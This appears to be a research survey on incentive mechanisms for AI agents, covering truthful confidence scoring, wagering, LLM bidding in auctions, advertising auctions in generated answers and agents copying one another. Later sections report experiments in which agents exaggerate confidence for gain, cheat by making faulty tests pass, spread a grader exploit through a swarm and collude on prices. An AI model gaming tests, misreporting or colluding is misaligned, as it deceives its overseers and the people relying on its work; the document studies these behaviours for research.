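Here x is the value of the place the agent gets (0 if it gets none), y is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not, and S is the Brier score for its report r.

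Zhou and colleagues compare this with a simpler rule that Craig Boutilier proposed in 2011, which they call Compensated Proper Scoring. It cancels the benefit and pays the Brier score, but leaves out the value of the place and the charge for the others' loss. The table shows the average payoffs in a constructed case with one place of value 1, a benefit of 1 and η = 1. The agent believes its answer is right with probability 0.5, and its best rival reports 0.6.

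| Rule | Report 0.5 (honest) | Report 0.61 | Gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | 0.750 | 1.738 | 0.988 |
| Compensated Proper Scoring | 0.750 | 0.738 | −0.012 |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | 0.750 | 0.638 | −0.112 |

Both compensated rules make honesty the best choice. Under Audited Pivot Scoring, lying loses the agent a further 0.1, because it replaces an answer that has a reported 0.6 chance of being right with one that has a 0.5 chance. This extra loss matters only for agents that make mistakes, since an agent that calculates perfectly will be honest under either rule. The Brier score is also necessary, because without it this agent would earn the same for any report below 0.6. The platform could then learn which answer to use, but not how likely each one is to be right.

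Random audits make payments much more variable without changing average payoffs. If ε is 0.1, an honest agent in the example averages 7.5 when the platform audits it and gets nothing otherwise. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, auditing a tenth of the answers raised payment variance to 15 times the full-audit level in one task and 30 times in another. With six agents, more than half the rounds had no audit. The guarantee assumes that agents don't mind such risks.

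The platform also has to know how much the agent benefits. If using the answer is worth 1 to the agent but the platform charges only 0.95, exaggerations of up to 0.22 are profitable under Compensated Proper Scoring. Under Audited Pivot Scoring with one place of value 1, the agent gains from exaggerating only if its belief is within about 0.05 of the rival's report. When Zhou and colleagues simulated 5% errors in the benefit, the platform still chose the same answers in the same order as with honest reports in 46.5% of cases under their rule, compared with about 15% under the simpler one. Neither rule covers a benefit the platform can't observe, such as the sales a firm makes when an answer recommends its product.

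### What the models reported

In the main experiment, six agents competed for two places on 200 web-search queries from AgentWebBench. Two agents ran on Qwen3-8B, two on the smaller Qwen3-4B and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers fixed each agent's answer and initial confidence, then asked for its confidence again under different payoff rules. The benefit and the weight on the Brier score were both 1.

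| Payoff rule | Average shift in confidence | Average distance from initial confidence | Agents below the cutoff that crossed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No benefit | 0 (baseline) | 0.185 | 0% |
| Benefit if used | +0.218 | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Benefit if used, plus Brier score | +0.070 | 0.225 | 51.6% |

The models clearly responded to the benefit, but the Brier score limited their exaggeration more than the theory predicts. With b and η both equal to 1, an agent raises its payoff by exaggerating by any amount less than 1 if that gets the answer used. An agent that maximised its payoff would therefore nearly always cross the cutoff, but only about half did.

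In the first row, where nothing was at stake, asking again moved the reports up or down by an average of 0.185. The theory treats an agent's belief as a definite number that it either reports or misreports, but for these models the number depended considerably on when the researchers asked.

In a second test, the models could call a tool that listed the average payoff of every permitted report. The tool did not mark the best report, and the models still chose which one to submit.

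| Payoff rule, with the tool | Average distance from initial confidence | Agents below the cutoff that crossed it | Same allocation as with honest reports | Reports with the highest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit plus Brier score | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% | 78.3% |
| Compensated Proper Scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% | 86.7% |

Under the plain Brier score, the tool raised the share of agents that crossed the cutoff from 51.6% to 75.3%. Some agents had therefore probably held back earlier because they had not worked out the payoffs, rather than because they preferred to be honest.

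The simpler compensated rule did better on three of the four measures. Audited Pivot Scoring had fewer crossings, and its reports were slightly more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.403 instead of 0.412. But these results show only that models mostly pick the highest payoff from a list. Zhou and colleagues did not test either compensated rule without the tool, so it is unclear whether describing the rule would be enough to make a model honest.

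The case for the more complex rule rests on simulations in which software chose the reports. When the researchers added random errors to the calculated payoffs, the reports changed the allocation in 18.6% of cases under Compensated Proper Scoring and 11.2% under Audited Pivot Scoring. Giving the Brier score eight times the weight would close most of this gap, but the audits would then add 64 times as much variance to the score payments.

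Other simulations show that exaggeration can worsen the system's choices. In 50 database failures, six specialist agents competed to have their diagnoses passed on, and the system chose two. The chosen diagnoses met the benchmark's success criterion 90.7% of the time with honest reports, but only 62.7% of the time when the software exploited a plain Brier score. Good calibration did not prevent exaggeration: in the web-search task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had by far the most accurate initial beliefs, but the software exaggerated its reports most. An agent that correctly gives its answer a low chance of being right may need to exaggerate more to reach the cutoff.

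### When a rival's report is evidence

Zhou and colleagues prove that honesty is an agent's best choice whatever it believes and whatever the others report. Their proof holds the agent's belief fixed while the others' reports vary, which assumes private values. This assumption fails if two agents rely on the same source and one has checked it. The following example is this report's own analysis.

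Agents 1 and 2 compete for one place of value 1 under Audited Pivot Scoring, with η = 1. Agent 2 has checked a source relevant to both answers, and the check was equally likely to turn out badly or well. Agent 1 has not seen the result, so it gives its own answer a chance of 0.5.

| Result of the check | Chance that agent 2's answer is right | Chance that agent 1's answer is right | Agent 1's average gain if it gets the place |
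|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 |
| Good | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |

If both agents report honestly, the platform makes the wrong choice every time. Agent 1's report of 0.5 beats agent 2's 0.3 when agent 1's answer is worse, and loses to agent 2's 0.6 when agent 1's answer is better. If agent 1 reports 0.61 instead, it always wins. It gains an extra 0.2 in the half of cases where an honest report would lose, and loses 0.012 on the Brier score, for an average net gain of about 0.09. Honest reporting is therefore not even a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

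The distortion can also go the other way. If a good result raised agent 2's chance to 0.9 instead of 0.6, agent 1 would never want the place and would do slightly better by reporting just under 0.3. This is the winner's curse, because agent 1 wins only when its rival has bad news about the source they share.

Compensated Proper Scoring keeps agent 1 honest, because its payment depends only on its own report and whether its own answer is right. But the platform still picks the worse answer each time, because it lacks the result of agent 2's check. That result changes agent 1's chance of being right by 0.6 and agent 2's by only 0.3, so single-crossing fails here, as it does in version 2 of the dataset case.

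Letting agent 1 see agent 2's report before it reports solves the problem under the simpler rule, because agent 1 then reports 0.2 or 0.8 and the better answer wins. Under Audited Pivot Scoring, the same change gives agent 2 a reason to lie. If the check went well, agent 2 can report 0.3, which leads agent 1 to report 0.2. Agent 2 then wins a place worth 0.6 to it, pays a charge of 0.2, and loses only 0.09 on the Brier score.

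For a more thorough repair, the platform would ask each agent what it found instead of how confident it is in its answer. The platform would combine the findings to choose an answer, and use audited outcomes instead of reported confidences to calculate the loss to the others. These would be data-driven payments like those of Bergemann and colleagues, so the platform would have to know how the findings bear on each answer. Zhou and colleagues' experiments couldn't reveal the problem, because they showed agents their rivals' reports but calculated every payoff from a fixed belief.

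### Stakes that set the weights

Instead of choosing a few answers, a platform can average all the agents' forecasts and give some of them more weight. In the mechanism that Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, propose, each agent submits a forecast and a stake, and the stakes serve as the weights. An agent with stake w receives

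w · (own score − others' score − c · w)

where the scores come from a proper scoring rule, the others' score is an average weighted by their stakes, and c is a constant that the platform chooses.

The agent's forecast affects only its own score, so an honest forecast is best for any positive stake w. If the agent expects to outscore the others by A, its average payout is wA − cw², which is highest at w = A/(2c). With c at 0.5, an agent that expects to be 0.1 ahead stakes 0.1, and one that expects to be behind stakes nothing. The stake therefore measures how much better the agent expects to do than the others, not how confident it is.

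This mechanism avoids the flaw in the example of agents 1 and 2. An older wagering mechanism compares each agent's score with an average that includes that score, which multiplies the agent's lead over the others by their share of all stakes. Suppose an agent stakes 1 and believes an event has a 50% chance, while a better-informed rival stakes 3 if the event will happen and 1 if it won't. The rival's share is 3/4 if the event happens and 1/2 if it doesn't, so the agent's score counts for more when the event happens, and the agent does best by forecasting 60% instead of the 50% it believes. In the new mechanism, the others' forecasts and stakes affect only the amount the platform subtracts from the agent's score, so they can't distort its forecast, even if they reveal information about the event.

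The platform may have to subsidise the payouts, but if scores lie between 0 and 1, it loses at most 1/(4c) on a question, however many agents take part. An uninformed agent can also profit when its rivals disagree. If two rivals with equal stakes forecast 0.2 and 0.8, their Brier scores average 0.66 whatever the outcome, while a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.75, so a small stake on 0.5 earns a guaranteed profit. A second version of the mechanism removes this profit by scoring the rivals' average forecast instead of averaging their scores, but an agent may then earn more when a rival's forecast improves.

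Luo and colleagues tested the mechanism with four open models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and two medical models, Aloe and BioMistral. They left the models unchanged and used the payouts as feedback to train a small network for each model, which sets the model's stake based on its internal state. The last column of the table shows a central method that uses the internal states of all the models.

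| Test | Equal weights | Stakes as weights | Central method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research questions, four copies of Aloe, one with the relevant abstract | 71.7% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| Medical research questions, four different models, one with a relevant and one with an irrelevant abstract | 74.6% | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| Medical exam questions (MedMCQA), four different models | 76.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
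| General knowledge (MMLU), four different models | 85.2% | 86.8% | 87.1% |

Using stakes worked almost as well as the central method and didn't require collecting the models' internal data. It beat the best single model (79.8% correct) on the medical exam questions but fell slightly short of Gemma-2-9B alone (87.2%) on general knowledge.

A synthetic forecasting test shows why weighting forecasts by relative stakes can work better than weighting them by stated confidence. The evidence often made the correct forecast less certain, so the one copy that had seen it seemed less confident than the others. Weighting by confidence gave a much larger error than equal weights, while weighting by stakes nearly eliminated the error with four copies.

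The forecasts in these tests came directly from the models' output probabilities, so the models had no opportunity to misreport. The tests therefore support the weighting method but not the claim that agents will forecast honestly. The theory also assumes that agents care only about the payout. An agent that also values influence itself will stake more than its expected lead justifies, and one that aims to steer the combined forecast has a reason to misreport its own.

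### Bidding in auctions

Auctions directly test whether models choose the report that pays best, because theory gives the exact best bid. Shah, Zhu and colleagues ran more than 1,000 auctions for *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024, updated September 2026). They tested five models: GPT-4o (August 2024), Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024), Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025), the reasoning model GPT-5-mini (August 2025) and the small Llama-3-8B. All five are more than a year old, so the results may not hold for current models.

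Each model bid against copies of itself, with instructions to maximise its expected profit. The table shows the average gap between actual bids and the theoretical best, as a percentage of the average best bid. The human figures are reconstructions from published experiments.

| Bidders | Second-price auction, private values | First-price auction, private values |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5.6% | 24.8% |
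| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 27.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% | 38.2% |

With private values, GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly as the theory prescribes. The other models made errors even in the second-price auction, where bidding one's value is a dominant strategy. People usually bid too much in this auction, but 81% of GPT-4o's mistaken bids were too low. GPT-4o's errors were no smaller at the end of 15 rounds with feedback than at the beginning.

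The way the rules were presented also affected the bids. In a second-price auction with correlated private values, GPT-4o's average error was 10.7% with sealed bids but 0.8% when the price rose step by step and the model decided at each step whether to stay in. Describing the sealed-bid auction in terms of a rising price, without changing the incentives, reduced the errors of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku but increased those of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

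In common-value auctions, where bidders differ only in their estimates of the prize's value, four of the five models made larger errors than with private values under both payment rules. The fifth, Llama-3-8B, did worse only in the first-price auction. Even GPT-5-mini's errors were substantial. In a separate test with GPT-4o as every bidder, Shah and colleagues varied the number of bidders and recorded the winner's average profit.

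| Bidders | First-price: average profit | First-price: winners with a profit | Second-price: average profit | Second-price: winners with a profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

The winner's curse gets worse with more bidders, because the highest of seven noisy estimates is usually further above the truth than the highest of four. Bidders should therefore become more cautious as their number grows, but GPT-4o did not lower its bids enough. People made the same mistake in a 1986 experiment by John Kagel and Dan Levin, where winners lost an average of $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven.

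The prize in the main common-value experiments was worth between 20 and 29. If the test with more bidders used the same range, a loss of 5.55 implies an average winning bid of about 30, which is above the prize's maximum value.

These errors strengthen the case for mechanisms in which agents report a signal instead of a bid. In the generalised Vickrey auction, the seller's calculations take the other reports into account, so the agent doesn't have to adjust its own report for what it would learn by winning. But it still has to recognise that honest reporting is in its interest, and Shah and colleagues did not test auctions of this kind.

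Even with private values, two models can bid differently in the same auction. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran a small second-price auction 30 times with each of two Llama models from the same provider. Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value of 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The bidder with the highest value won every trial, so checking only the outcomes would have missed the difference. But a bid of 75 would have lost if a rival had valued the item at 80.

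### Advice from a biased adviser

An adviser may benefit from a report even if nobody pays for it. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, an adviser observes a number ω between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a user, who then chooses an action. The user wants the action to equal ω, while the adviser wants it to equal ω + b. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen action and its own ideal action.

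If the user believed every message, the adviser would overstate ω by b, and a user who expects this would discount the message. In equilibrium, the adviser reveals only which of several intervals contains ω, and the user picks the middle of that interval. When ω is at the boundary between two intervals, the adviser must be indifferent between the two resulting actions, so each interval must be 4b longer than the one before it. With b = 0.12, only two intervals fit, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. At ω = 0.26, the adviser wants the user to pick 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both of the user's possible actions, 0.13 and 0.63.

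In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested language models in the adviser's role with 39,569 calls. They began with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B, and later added the reasoning models GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. The pooled results leave out Llama-3.3-70B because 16% of its messages were unusable.

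The models typically stated ω plus their bias, b, rather than a vague interval. When b was 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of ω + b. When b was 0.12, the messages carried about 82% of the information about ω, compared with 18% in the most informative equilibrium. Instructions to be honest or to maximise the payoff made almost no difference.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues call this behaviour over-revealing. The messages are highly informative, but they are not honest by the definition in the first section, because the reported number differs from the one the adviser observed. A user who knows the bias can subtract it and recover ω, but one who takes the number literally will do exactly what the adviser wants.

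The reasoning models could also produce the equilibrium intervals when the prompt told them the number of intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84 to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80%, while the four older models almost never did. When the prompt didn't give the number, none of the models used the equilibrium intervals.

This restraint is weak evidence of honesty, because the models would have gained nothing by being vague. The researchers modelled the user as a statistical procedure that learned what each kind of message meant. Such a user corrects for a constant exaggeration, so a fully revealing adviser with a bias of 0.12 has an average loss of only 0.12² = 0.014. With the two equilibrium intervals, its loss would have been 0.050. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore propose to test the models next in a setting where being vague would benefit them.

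## When AI outputs change one another

In most of the examples so far, an agent's report changed what others knew about an item, but not the item itself or what other agents reported. AI outputs can change both. Two advertisements in one generated answer compete for the same click, so each is worth less beside the other. An agent that sees a colleague's answer before submitting its own may copy it. Neither effect is the same as interdependent values, and a simple test identifies each one:

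- An output has an externality on another output if removing it would change the other's value, even if everyone's information stayed the same.
- An output influences another agent if hiding it would change what that agent submits, even if the agent's own evidence stayed the same.

A report that merely informs changes neither the thing assessed nor what another agent would find by assessing it. In the dataset case, B learns what the data are worth when A's agent reports that the quality is 3. But the data would be just as good without the report, and B's agent would get the same result by testing them.

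An externality alone gives nobody a reason to lie. If each advertiser could report what every possible complete answer is worth to it, values would be private and VCG payments would make honesty a dominant strategy. But nobody can list every possible answer or find the best one. Influence is a different problem because it changes the reports that every mechanism relies on.

### Auctioning an answer word by word

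*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposes an auction for text that several advertisers want to shape. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random according to probabilities it assigns. In the auction, each advertiser supplies its own language model and a bid. For every token, the platform averages the models' probabilities, using the bids as weights. In the paper's example, a resort and an airline get one advertisement that mentions both.

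Suppose only two tokens are possible. The resort's model gives the first a probability of 80%, and the airline's gives it 30%. If both bid 1, the first token appears with probability 55%, compared with 30% if the resort bids nothing. The resort's bid therefore changes the token in 25% of draws. Under the token auction's version of the second-price rule, the resort pays the lowest bid that would have made the same change in those draws, which averages 0.39. It pays nothing in the other draws.

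Dütting and colleagues assume only that an advertiser prefers one list of probabilities to another if every probability in it is closer to the advertiser's own, without overshooting. Their guarantee is weaker than truthfulness because they don't assume that advertisers can assign a numerical value to each list. It ensures that a higher bid never leads to a worse list and that an advertiser pays more only for a better one. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, which is also common in machine learning, lacks this property. If two models both give a token a probability of 50% but disagree about two others, a log average with equal bids can raise that token's probability to 56%, although both advertisers want 50%.

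Dütting and colleagues also assume that advertisers supply their real models, because they consider it implausible that anyone could usefully distort one. In the two-token example, however, the resort could easily do so by supplying a model that always chose the first token. Its bid of 1 would then raise that token's probability to 65%, for an average payment of 0.14. With its real model, it would have to bid 2.33 and pay 0.25 for the same result.

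A token's value to an advertiser also depends on the tokens around it. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, describe an advertiser that pays for every token of "For the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via" and then loses the auction for the next token, which would have been its name.

### Auctioning complete replies

Soumalias and colleagues avoid this problem by auctioning whole replies. Their mechanism, MOSAIC, works as follows:

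1. A language model writes a number of candidate replies, using a prompt that briefly describes each advertiser.
2. Each advertiser reports its reward for each candidate. It can also supply a language model, from which the platform calculates the rewards.
3. The platform draws one candidate at random. A candidate's chance is proportional to exp(total reward / τ), with a correction that favours replies the platform's ordinary model would have written. A higher τ keeps the result closer to that model.
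4. Each advertiser pays an amount that leaves it with an average utility of τ · log(average of exp(own reward / τ)). The average uses the chances the candidates would have had without that advertiser's report.

Because advertisers value complete replies, their rewards already include the effect of appearing beside someone else. Suppose there are three equally natural candidates, one that mentions only A, one that mentions only B and one that mentions both. A mention alone is worth 2 to the advertiser. A joint mention is worth 1.5 to each if they are partners, such as a resort and an airline, but only 0.5 to each if they are rivals. With τ = 1, the results are:

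| | Chance of the joint reply | A's average reward | A's average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | 58% | 1.29 | 0.29 |
| Rivals | 16% | 0.92 | 0.37 |

Honesty is a dominant strategy however many candidate replies there are. VCG payments would guarantee this only if the platform could find the best distribution over all possible replies. In 1,250 test runs with Llama-2-7b-chat and two advertisers, Soumalias and colleagues found that 20 candidates were enough to get close to that distribution.

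MOSAIC therefore doesn't have to assume that advertisers supply their real models. However, the proof takes the candidate replies as given, even though the advertisers' own descriptions influence which ones the model writes. Soumalias and colleagues say these descriptions should be accurate and easy to verify, but the payments don't enforce this. An honest advertiser can also lose money if some candidates are bad for it, though staying out wouldn't protect it from those replies either. Bergemann and colleagues' data-driven VCG payments extend this setting to advertisers that also know something about the users.

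### Advertisements that take one another's clicks

MOSAIC needs every advertiser's reward for every candidate. *Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2025) uses less information. For each advertisement and each position in the answer, the platform estimates a standalone click rate, which is the chance of a click if no other advertisement appears. A model of user behaviour then predicts how advertisements reduce one another's clicks. Each advertiser reports only its value per click.

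They study two such models. In the multinomial logit model, the user looks at all the advertisements at once and picks at most one, so the order doesn't matter. In the cascade model, the user reads from the top and stops at the first click. Suppose two advertisements would each be clicked 50% of the time if shown alone. When they are shown together, each gets a click a third of the time in the logit model. In the cascade model, the first gets a click 50% of the time and the second 25%.

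By the monotonicity theorem, payments can make advertisers honest only if the allocation is monotone, meaning that a higher bid never lowers an advertiser's chance of a click. Balseiro and colleagues can compute the best allocation quickly for the logit model, so VCG payments work there. They also found a fast algorithm for the cascade model with an approximation ratio just above 4, but could not show that it is monotone. Their monotone algorithm's ratio grows with the logarithm of the number of positions.

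*A Truthful-in-Expectation 2-Approximation for Pair-Specific Cascade Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Gao and Cai, 2026) shows that this danger exists even with three advertisements. Its example uses the simplified measure of value behind the algorithm with a ratio near 4. When an advertiser raises its bid from 0.4 to 0.6, the best allocation by this measure changes. The advertiser moves from a position with a standalone rate of 90% to one with a rate of 60%, and its rivals move too. By the simplified measure, the advertiser's chance of a click rises from 50% to 60%, but its actual chance falls from 48.6% to 38.3%. This doesn't prove that the fast algorithm itself fails, because the algorithm only approximately maximises the measure.

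### A truthful auction for cascades

Jiang, Gao and Cai's own mechanism is monotone and has a ratio of 2, for any table of click rates:

1. Each advertiser reports its value per click.
2. The platform considers every permitted assignment of advertisements to positions, and every choice of which advertisement the reader will see last. It gives each combination the score (sum of value × standalone rate) / (1 + sum of the standalone rates of all but the last advertisement).
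3. It picks the combination with the highest score.
4. It always shows the last advertisement, but it shows each earlier one only with probability 1/(1 + its own rate + the rates of the advertisements between it and the last one).
5. It charges each advertiser the loss its participation causes to the others, converted into a price per click.

The platform doesn't have to check the combinations one by one, because linear programming finds the best one quickly.

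Suppose the platform can show at most two of three advertisements, and each has the same click rate in every position.

| Advertisement | Value per click | Standalone rate | Value if shown alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 50% | 4 |
| B | 7 | 50% | 3.5 |
| C | 30 | 10% | 3 |

A and B are the two best advertisements individually but the worst pair. The score is highest when the advertisement with the higher rate comes last, so the platform divides by 1 plus the lower rate.

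| Pair | Sum of the two values | Score | Value if always shown, in the best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7.5 | 7.5 / 1.5 = 5.00 | 5.75 |
| A and C | 7.0 | 7.0 / 1.1 = 6.36 | 6.60 |
| B and C | 6.5 | 6.5 / 1.1 = 5.91 | 6.15 |

A and B each take half the readers from whichever output comes second, while C takes only a tenth, so the platform picks A and C. It puts C first and shows it with probability 1/1.1, or 91%, so C gets a click 9.1% of the time. The reader reaches A in the other 90.9% of cases and clicks on it half the time, which is 45.5%. Both click rates are the standalone rates divided by 1.1. The average value is 30 × 0.091 + 8 × 0.455 = 6.36, which equals the score.

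Without A, the best score would be 5.91. With A present, C gets 2.73, so A pays the difference, which is 3.18 on average, or 7 per click. By the same calculation, C pays 15 per click. These are the lowest bids at which each would still have won. If A bid less than 7, the platform would choose B and C, and if C bid less than 15, it would choose A and B.

Leaving out C 9% of the time makes the mechanism truthful, even though it looks wasteful. It reduces every selected advertisement's clicks by the same factor, whatever the order of the earlier ones, so the score equals the value the platform actually delivers. The available lotteries also don't depend on the bids. The platform is therefore running a VCG auction over a fixed menu of lotteries, and it can find the best one. The mechanism is "truthful in expectation", meaning that honesty is best on average over the lottery and the user's clicks.

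The proof of the ratio starts from the complete best possible display and cuts it off where the reader stops. An advertisement is in the remaining part exactly when the reader reaches it, so the standalone values in that part add up, on average, to the value of the whole display. Let r be the highest value of (sum of value × rate) / (1 + sum of all rates) over all assignments. In each possible remaining part, the standalone values add up to at most r · (1 + sum of its rates). The rates in that part add up, on average, to the chance that the reader clicks on anything, which is at most 1. The best display is therefore worth at most 2r, and the mechanism always achieves at least r.

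The ratio comes close to 2 when one valuable advertisement with a low click rate competes with many low-value ones. In 12,000 small simulated auctions, the mechanism averaged 85% to 93% of the best possible value, depending on the setting, compared with 35% to 49% for the earlier monotone algorithm. These figures assume the platform knows the click rates. With large random errors in the estimates, the average fell to 78% and the worst case to 26%, and honesty may no longer be the best strategy for advertisers. The mechanism also gives advertisers no reason to reveal what they know about their own click rates.

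Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful by Omission*, independently found a similar mechanism for answers whose order is fixed before the auction. Their mechanism may leave out the last advertisement as well as earlier ones, because the platform can't choose which one comes last. For two advertisements with click rates of 50%, it shows the first half the time and the second two-thirds of the time, so each gets a click 25% of the time. A refined version has a ratio of 2 − (1 − δ)^(K − 1) if it shows at most K advertisements and no click rate is above δ. With three advertisements and click rates of at most 10%, the ratio is only 1.19. No rule that keeps the order fixed can guarantee a better ratio, even if all bids are honest.

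### Learning the interactions from data

The cascade model assumes that an advertisement affects others only by taking their clicks. In practice, showing two similar products side by side might invite a comparison that helps one of them. In *LLM-Auction*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) train a language model to account for such effects. The model receives the user's question, the candidate advertisements and the bids, and writes the answer directly. A second model predicts the clicks on each advertisement from the complete answer. Training alternates between updating the second model with user feedback and teaching the first to prefer answers with a higher total of bid times predicted clicks. The first model is penalized for breaking the rules on inserting advertisements and for straying from the original model.

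Zhao and colleagues prove that the ideal version of this rule is monotone, so truthful payments exist, but calculating them for every answer would take too much computation. Each advertiser instead pays its own bid for each expected click, which gives it a reason to bid below its value. Suppose half the answers mention an advertisement, and readers click on it 40% of the time when it appears. If the weight on staying close to the original model is 0.1, the advertiser's equilibrium bid is 0.5 below its value per click. Advertisers that maximise their total value subject to a required return on spending have no such reason to lower their bids, and their best bid is their value divided by the required return. These results hold for the ideal rule with unbiased click predictions, and a trained model only approximates these conditions.

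Advertisements also affect the rest of the answer, and the user doesn't bid in the auction. Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, add the value of the advertisement-free content to the total that the auction maximises. An advertiser can take part only if its bid is at least that content's value divided by the advertisement's relevance. If the content is worth 0.6, an advertiser with a relevance of 0.3 has to bid at least 2, and one with a relevance of 0.1 at least 6.

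### Agents that copy one another

The advertisers in these auctions compete within one answer, but each knows what it wants before the auction starts. AI agents that work together, however, may change their answers when they see what others have submitted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code just to pass particular tests. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the faulty test, report the fault, or cheat by making the test pass.

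In most of the experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, usually labelled as accepted or rejected. The table shows results from several experiments with the model gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent could see | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from others (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
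| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with the same warning | 20% |

Vaid could change the label while leaving the code the same, so the experiments separate the effect of code that shows how to pass the test from that of a label that suggests cheating is allowed. Both seem to matter. Who actually wrote the code also made a large difference. When shown a cheat that another agent had written, 48 of 84 agents copied it, but only 11 of 84 copied one that the experimenters had written. The author named in the record mattered less. When the record presented the same accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with all 84 when it named a teammate. Even a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests led 30 of 68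 lone agents to cheat.

The share of gpt-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86% when they could see one accepted cheat, and the share of gpt-5.6-terra agents rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid also placed agents in 12 networks of 256. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. The share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%. The habit didn't always persist, as none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

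Similar behaviour has appeared without a planted cheater. In a swarm of theorem-proving agents that Paglieri and colleagues studied in 2026, one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader and put it in a shared library. According to tbreak, the swarm then cleared its remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected but had no way to stop the others. Outside controlled experiments, it is harder to tell whether agents influenced one another or were already inclined to cheat. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation notes that the agents in one incident would probably have found the message board that spread the bad behaviour only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

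### What copying does to a mechanism

These agents were writing code, not reporting assessments, but a mechanism that shows agents one another's reports faces the same risk. In the earlier example, eleven agents independently test a dataset. Each test is right 80% of the time, and the majority is right 98.8% of the time. Now suppose the agents report in turn. Each sees all the earlier reports and states whichever conclusion is more likely, relying on its own test if the evidence is balanced. Once one conclusion leads by two reports, every later agent repeats it, because a single test can't outweigh two. The majority is then right only 94.1% of the time, so it is wrong about five times as often.

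The information disappears because agents report conclusions instead of test results, even though every agent in this example is honest and careful. If each agent reported its own result, as the mechanisms in earlier sections require, seeing the earlier reports would do no harm. But an agent that is easily swayed may not keep its own result separate from what it has read.

The order also gives early agents more power. If the dataset is poor and the first two agents falsely report that it is good, the other nine will repeat this if they think the first two are honest. With sealed reports, the majority would be wrong only 8.6% of the time when the same two agents lie. An agent with a stake in the decision therefore gains much more from lying if it can report early.

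Payments for agreement stop working when an agent can see its peer's report, because the agent can match that report every time without running a test. Crémer and McLean's side bets have the same weakness.

### Sealed reports or open deliberation

Sealed simultaneous reports prevent agents from copying one another or exploiting the order of reporting, and they make collusion harder. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profits, sold the same product in a simulated market. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers.

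Sealing agents' reports from one another doesn't make the reports independent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes conformity, where agents reinforce one another's errors, from monoculture, where similar models fail on the same inputs. Sealing prevents conformity but not monoculture. When Anthropic started 30 agents based on the same model at the same time, 18 of them gave a branch of their code the same name.

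The case for open deliberation is that agents can correct one another and divide up the work. In Vaid's tests with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. If only one agent notices a misread file format, it can explain the mistake to the others, whereas in a sealed vote it would be outvoted. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum search software for security flaws. They found 266, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter of the computation. About half of the group's flaws were in parts of the code that the separate agents weren't told to search, and elsewhere the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so each found some that the other missed.

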